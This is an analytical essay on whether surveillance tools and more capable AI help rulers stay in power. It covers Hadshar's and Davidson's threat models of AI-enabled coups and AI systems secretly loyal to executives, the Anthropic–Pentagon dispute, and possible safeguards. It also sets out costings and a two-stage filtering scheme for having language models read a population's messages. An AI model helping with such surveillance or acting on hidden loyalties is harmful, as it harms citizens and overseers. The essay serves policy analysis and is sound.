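The evidence that surveillance prolongs rule is much weaker than the evidence that governments divert it. The evidence of diversion includes infected phones, court files, police admissions, and reports that at least 30 governments that bought spyware have spied on critics. Only one broad study examines regime collapse, and its main estimate disappears when researchers compare each regime with itself over time. The studies of protest are better, but they measure a threat to rulers rather than whether rulers lose power.

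A moderate benefit is still quite possible, since the data fit a one-third reduction in the yearly risk of collapse about as well as no reduction. But governments that relied heavily on digital repression fell in Tunisia, Egypt, Sudan, Bangladesh and Syria, so the data don't fit the idea that the tools used so far make rulers nearly impossible to remove. The strongest case for a benefit is that police can break up small, organised opposition before it attracts a crowd. Nobody has yet shown how many governments would have fallen if their police had been unable to do this.

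## What the record implies for more capable AI

Some researchers think advanced AI could make rulers nearly impossible to remove, although existing surveillance tools have not done so. The record of cameras, spyware and internet shutdowns is evidence about this claim only if AI would protect rulers in a similar way.

### The argument that AI could concentrate power

In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the career advice group 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought bases the argument on labour rather than surveillance. Big projects need many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. A leader has to persuade those people that the project is good, or at least acceptable. If AI systems did the work, a small group could do things that most people would refuse to help with. Whoever had the best systems would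 gain most, especially if AI began to improve AI and one developer pulled far ahead.

Hadshar describes several ways this advantage could become political power. Someone could use AI to seize an army or a government. A company or country could become so rich that existing institutions no longer constrain it. A government that collected most of its taxes from AI companies would have less reason to look after its citizens. People could lose the ability to understand what is happening and organise against it, for example because their AI advisers favour the companies that built them.

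Power could become concentrated this way without a coup. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar describes a hypothetical America that still holds elections, but where nobody has a job and a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. Parties choose candidates with the help of biased AI, and voters back whoever promises the best handouts.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar focus on seizures of power. They worry that military AI systems might obey a head of state instead of the law, that AI systems might be secretly loyal to somebody, such as an executive of the company that built them, or that a few people might have sole access to AI that is very good at hacking and strategy. Coup plotters have always needed some soldiers to join them and the rest to stay out of the way, and AI could reduce or remove that need.

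Hadshar also expects such rule to last. People whose work nobody needs can't usefully strike, and an uprising would have little chance against automated forces. A dictator's values could outlive him if AI systems went on applying them. Other countries conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union, but a single power that dominated the world would have no rivals to do the same.

She doesn't think any of this is certain. AI may turn out less capable than she fears, or competition may spread similar systems widely. Voters, courts and the press have strong reasons to resist if they can tell what is happening. Leaders who doubt that an AI would obey them may not risk using it in a coup.

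### Incumbents and outsiders

Nearly everything in the surveillance record concerns people who already hold office, such as presidents, ruling parties and police chiefs. An executive who planted secret loyalties in an army's AI would be an outsider, so we can learn almost nothing about that danger from the record of Huawei's cameras.

Some cases fall in between, such as a president who uses a loyal automated army to cancel an election. He would already hold office but would be taking powers he had never had. The record helps us judge whether, before that point, he would acquire the tools and use them on opponents, and whether courts would stop him. It doesn't help us judge the cancellation itself, because cameras and spyware can't use force.

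The difference also affects which remedies make sense. Qureshi presses Hadshar on whether limiting one group's power just increases another's, and Hadshar agrees that this is a real concern. Government oversight of AI companies makes a coup by executives harder, but gives officials more control over the technology. A well-meaning company might secretly keep the ability to switch off its systems if a government abused them, and an audit for secret loyalties would remove that check. People who worry mainly about executives will probably want more government oversight, but the surveillance record is a reason to ask who would oversee the government.

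### The people a surveillance state needs

A government that watches its population needs staff to collect information, analyse it and act on it. Cameras and phone taps have replaced many of the collectors. Analysis has remained a bottleneck, which is why Anastasopoulos and Lian doubted that AI could find unknown dissidents. Their objection assumes that people have to check what the software finds.

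Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the US government can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little on its own, but AI can combine them into a full picture of anybody's life, automatically and on a huge scale. The government could do this without installing cameras, hacking phones or otherwise collecting new data, so the change would be hard for outsiders to notice.

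AI has done much less to replace the people who act on the information. Police still have to make arrests, and soldiers can still refuse to fire on a crowd. Amodei says current systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that such weapons can't be trusted to exercise the judgement that professional troops do. As long as this is true, AI will help governments much more with the targeted arrests Xu describes than with stopping mass protests.

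The history of surveillance technology may be a fair guide to the effects of AI that only analyses information, but a poor guide to those of AI that could also replace police and soldiers.

### The cost of reading everyone's messages

At 2025 prices, having a small AI model read and give a verdict on every message sent by 10 million people would cost about $900,000 a year. This assumes that each person sends 50 messages a day and that each message is 30 tokens long. A token is usually a word or part of one. Google charged $0.10 per million tokens for text that its Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model read, so reading all 15 billion tokens would cost about $1,500 a day. It charged $0.40 per million tokens for text that the model wrote, so a five-token verdict on each message would add $1,000 a day.

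People could do the same job, but a reader who spent five seconds on each message would get through 5,760 in an eight-hour day. To read 500 million messages a day, the state would need about 87,000 readers, nearly as many people as the Stasi employed in 1989. Even at $5,000 each, they would cost more than $430 million a year.

The government would first have to get hold of the messages, so the calculation fits countries where most people use services the state can already read. Intercepting and storing them would also cost money.

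Using AI to read what people write has the same false-alarm problem as facial recognition in a crowd. If 1,000 people in a population of 10 million are organisers, a model that classifies 99% of organisers and 99% of everyone else correctly would flag 990 organisers and about 100,000 other people.

A more capable model could help with the checking. Suppose a better model, at $3 per million tokens, reread a year of messages from everyone flagged. Reading those 55 billion or so tokens would cost roughly $166,000. If this model was also right 99% of the time, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first model's, about 980 organisers and 1,000 other people would still be flagged, few enough for the police to investigate by hand.

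That result depends heavily on the mistakes being unrelated. Two models that read the same joke about burning down the ministry might both take it seriously. Real organisers would learn to avoid suspicious words or stop writing things down. The 99% figure is also invented, and a security service would struggle to measure the true one because it doesn't know who most of the organisers are.

### Why false flags may not stop a government

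A police force in a democracy that wrongly accused 100,000 people would face lawsuits and angry voters. In a country without independent courts, the same mistake would mostly hurt the people accused. The police can stop them on the metro, refuse them train tickets or send an officer to warn them, without jailing anyone. If each warning took an hour, 100,000 warnings would keep about 50 officers busy for a year. Some of the people warned would never have protested, but their friends would hear about the warning and become more careful.

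This tolerance has limits. If the government punishes loyal people as often as disloyal ones, loyalty no longer protects anybody, and people have less reason to stay quiet. The government may also need to act quickly. If a march is tomorrow, warning 100,000 people in a single eight-hour shift would take 12,500 officers. False flags that are only a nuisance in quiet times therefore become a serious obstacle in a crisis, unless a second check has already shortened the list.

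### Language models in state monitoring

In February 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported banning a group of users, apparently in China, who had used ChatGPT to write sales material and fix code for a tool that monitored social media. According to the users' own material, the tool watched for posts about protests in Western countries and passed reports to Chinese security services. It seemed to run on Llama, a model that Meta lets people download.

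In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts that seemed to have links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and flag trips by Uyghurs. The Golden Shield already alerts police when a blacklisted petitioner books a ticket, so the proposed system would extend an old method from listed individuals to an ethnic group.

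These reports are good evidence that people working for security services, or hoping to sell to them, want language models for monitoring. They are weaker evidence that the services have working systems, because some describe only proposals and people who sell surveillance tools exaggerate. OpenAI can also see only its own users. A government that runs a downloaded model on its own computers will not appear in any company's report, so nobody can estimate from these cases how common such monitoring is.

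Academic tests suggest that language models could do surveillance analysis. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave language models Reddit comments and asked them to infer facts about the writers, such as where they lived. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and the model was much cheaper and faster than people.

Identifying somebody by name is harder. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on users of the technology forum Hacker News, after removing details that directly identified them. The agent correctly named about two thirds of them, and about nine in ten of the names it gave were right. These users had linked their accounts to their real identities, so they had probably left more traces than a careful dissident would. But one wrong name in ten would matter little to police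 whose evidence the courts rarely question. Few of the Moscow rulings on protesters mentioned how police had identified them.

### Where the comparison with surveillance tools holds

General AI models have even more ordinary uses than street cameras do, and a model that summarises supply reports can also summarise a file on an activist. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contracts that the US Defense Department signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to military intelligence and "warfighting".

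More capable AI would also be easier to divert from its intended purpose than surveillance technology has been. Moscow's police turned a crime-fighting network on protesters by changing the list of people it searched for, whereas the operator of a language model would only have to type a different instruction.

Oversight of AI is weak in much the same way as oversight of earlier surveillance technology. The Intercept, the news site where Biddle works, had to sue the government for the contract documents, and many were heavily redacted. The civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) warned in a court brief about the dangers of using AI tools on data that the Defense Department and other agencies already hold. Officials in many countries justify AI on national security grounds, as they did cameras and spyware, and judges tend to defer to such claims.

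Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. Nobody has comparable data on language models, and it may be harder to gather, because a ministry that already uses a model for paperwork could start monitoring people with it without buying anything.

### Where the comparison may fail

A handful of companies make the most capable AI, and their customers often use it over the internet on computers the companies control. NSO failed to hold its customers to their terms and says it can't see whom they target. An AI company that hosts its own model can, in principle, read the requests and cut off a customer the same day. It also has millions of other customers, so losing one government need not ruin it. Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies with links to the Chinese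 Communist Party.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken suppliers' control. OpenAI could ban the users who were selling the monitoring tool, but it couldn't switch off the tool because it ran on Meta's Llama. Meta couldn't recall the copies either. Supplier limits can therefore delay a government at most until an open model is good enough for the task, and sorting messages doesn't require the best model available.

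Opponents can use AI too. Hadshar told Qureshi that AI tools might let large numbers of people coordinate much faster than before, though she added that coup plotters could use the same tools. In the model of prevention and protest discussed earlier, better technology helped the opposition at first and the government later, and AI could put us in either stage. Dissidents who plan a march with a commercial chatbot also leave a record of the plan with the company, and a court or ministry may be able to make the company hand it over.

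These differences make AI look less useful to rulers than the simple comparison suggests. But if AI replaced the people who enforce orders, it would look more useful. Past failures of surveillance to save governments would then be misleadingly reassuring, because several of those governments fell when such people refused to obey.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The best test so far of whether suppliers can limit how governments use their AI is a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. The government was already using Anthropic's model, Claude, on its classified networks. According to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the company's contracts had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

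In January 2026 the Department asked to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic refused to drop its two limits. The Department threatened to stop using Claude, to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop the limits. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradict each other, since the Department would be calling Claude both dangerous and essential.

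Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. The administration complained that a private company was trying to control military decisions. That is a reasonable concern, because voters can't remove a company's chief executive the way they can remove a president.

The disagreement is about what the law allows. If mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal, as Parnell said, Anthropic's limit on it would not have kept the Department from doing anything lawful. Amodei argues that some of it is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI, and he gives the purchase of personal data as an example. If he is right, a promise to stay within the law would still permit some of the surveillance he objects to.

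On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Department cancelled its contracts with the company, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But it required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

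### What the courts have decided

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin granted the company a preliminary injunction (*Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*). In August she struck down the designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order against contractors who did business with the company.

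The appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September. By two votes to one, it found it reasonable to label as a supply chain risk a company that refused to let the military use its products for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing national security work. The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed with the majority about whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

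On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

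For now, the government may not punish Anthropic under one law but may exclude it under another. Judge Lin's ruling also left open whether a company's choice about how customers may use its technology is itself protected speech, according to *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) by EFF, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court.

### The replacement supplier

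Anthropic's refusal didn't leave the Pentagon without a model for long. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department for classified work on the day Hegseth gave his order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes terms that let the Department use the AI for all lawful purposes, but not for "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information.

After a public backlash, OpenAI announced extra wording on 2 March that rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data the government has bought. The wording covers Amodei's main example. The next day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that nobody had formally signed it.

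OpenAI also relies on technical limits. It runs the model on its own cloud systems, controls the safety software, and has staff with security clearance working alongside the government. It says this lets it check for itself whether the Department keeps to the terms, and that it could end the contract if the Department broke them. These safeguards are stronger than those NSO offered.

Critics doubt that OpenAI's limits on surveillance in its Pentagon contract are enough. *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, calls the company's claim about surveillance "misleading at best". The wording leaves gaps. A ban on intentional surveillance may not cover Americans whose messages turn up in a search for somebody else. The protection doesn't extend to foreigners, and a contract with the Defense Department doesn't bind other agencies. Intelligence agencies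 within the Department, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement, which OpenAI could sign or refuse.

Outsiders can't be sure what the contract contains. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept obtained a version in which the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the clause. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the final, signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Even if the signed contract included the clause, that would not prove an intention to spy on Americans, since an army would have little use for a model that refused to discuss weapons.

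None of this is evidence that the Pentagon has used either company's models against domestic opponents. The dispute does suggest that one company's refusal can't do much while others are willing to sell. The Department had contracts with four leading AI companies and needed only one of them to agree. Anthropic says its designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, which will presumably make the other three more reluctant to refuse. EFF concludes that privacy should not depend on private negotiations between a company and the military, and wants Congress to pass a law instead.

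### Safeguards the record supports

Experience with surveillance technology gives some evidence about which checks work, though it comes from a small number of cases, mostly in democracies. The table compares these checks with possible equivalents for AI.

| Safeguard | Experience with surveillance tools | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators who can search government files | Prosecutors raided Costa Rica's presidential offices, and the president closed his data unit | Auditors or legislators who can read what officials asked a model to do |
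| Legal limits on whom police may search for | A British court forced police to tighten their rules; Russia's laws set no useful limit | A law on whose data a model may analyse, including data the state has bought |
| Independent technical checks | Laboratories found Pegasus on phones when governments denied using it | Outside tests for secret loyalties and hidden instructions |
| Public access to records | Information requests revealed facial recognition on British council cameras | Publication of contracts and of any changes to them |
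| A supplier's terms of use | Governments used spyware on journalists despite promising not to | Terms that the supplier can check, backed by law |
| A stated purpose, such as counterterrorism | Officials widened it, or called their opponents terrorists | Little value without one of the checks above |

Courts, free media and active civil groups were associated with less misuse of Huawei equipment in democracies, and every successful check in the table depends on at least one of them. A court ruling has very little effect if the government ignores the court, as Glukhin's case showed.

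Some of the remedies in the 80,000 Hours profile fit this experience well. Hadshar wants governments and companies to be open about what AI systems can do and how they use them, and wants better protection for whistleblowers. Leaks and insiders exposed much of the surveillance abuse we know about. She also suggests giving legislatures and auditors access to the best AI so they can keep up with the agencies they supervise. Surveillance technology offers no real precedent for this, but a committee with a few lawyers would struggle to review millions of queries by hand.

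The record gives less support to the proposal to rely on contracts between AI companies and governments. Contracts might work better for AI than they did for spyware, because the AI company can monitor how the government uses its model. The company loses that advantage if the government runs the model on its own computers.

She also proposes training AI to follow the law. An AI trained this way might have refused to help with Moscow's preventive detentions if Russian law had clearly forbidden them. But the law was vague enough to give the police some cover, so an AI that obeyed it faithfully might have helped. The safeguard depends on the quality of the law and of the people who interpret it, and it would hardly constrain a ruler entrenched enough to write his own laws.

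### What would count against each view

There would be less reason to worry that AI will entrench rulers if governments that use it to monitor everyone's messages keep losing elections as often as similar governments that don't use it this way. The same is true if the number of police and informers stays high after AI arrives, because rulers would still depend on many people who could refuse. The 80,000 Hours profile implies that the case would also be weaker if AI research did not speed itself up much, or if several competitors stayed close behind the leader.

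The prediction that AI will be one more moderately useful tool could also be wrong. It would count against this prediction if arrests of organisers rose soon after police adopted language models, in places where repression had been steady, and protests then stopped spreading between cities. It would be much stronger evidence if a government survived mass unrest by using automated forces after its soldiers had refused to act, or if a government issued an order compelling an AI company to remove its safeguards. The Pentagon has threatened such an order but has not issued one.

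Governments fall too rarely for statistics on their collapse to settle the debate. A decline in repression won't settle it either, because, as Hadshar notes, a ruler who was certain to stay in power would have little rational reason to censor people or torture dissidents. If a country with very capable AI makes fewer political arrests each year, its government may have become more tolerant, or it may no longer fear losing power. A better sign would be whether it still loses court cases and elections and accepts the results.
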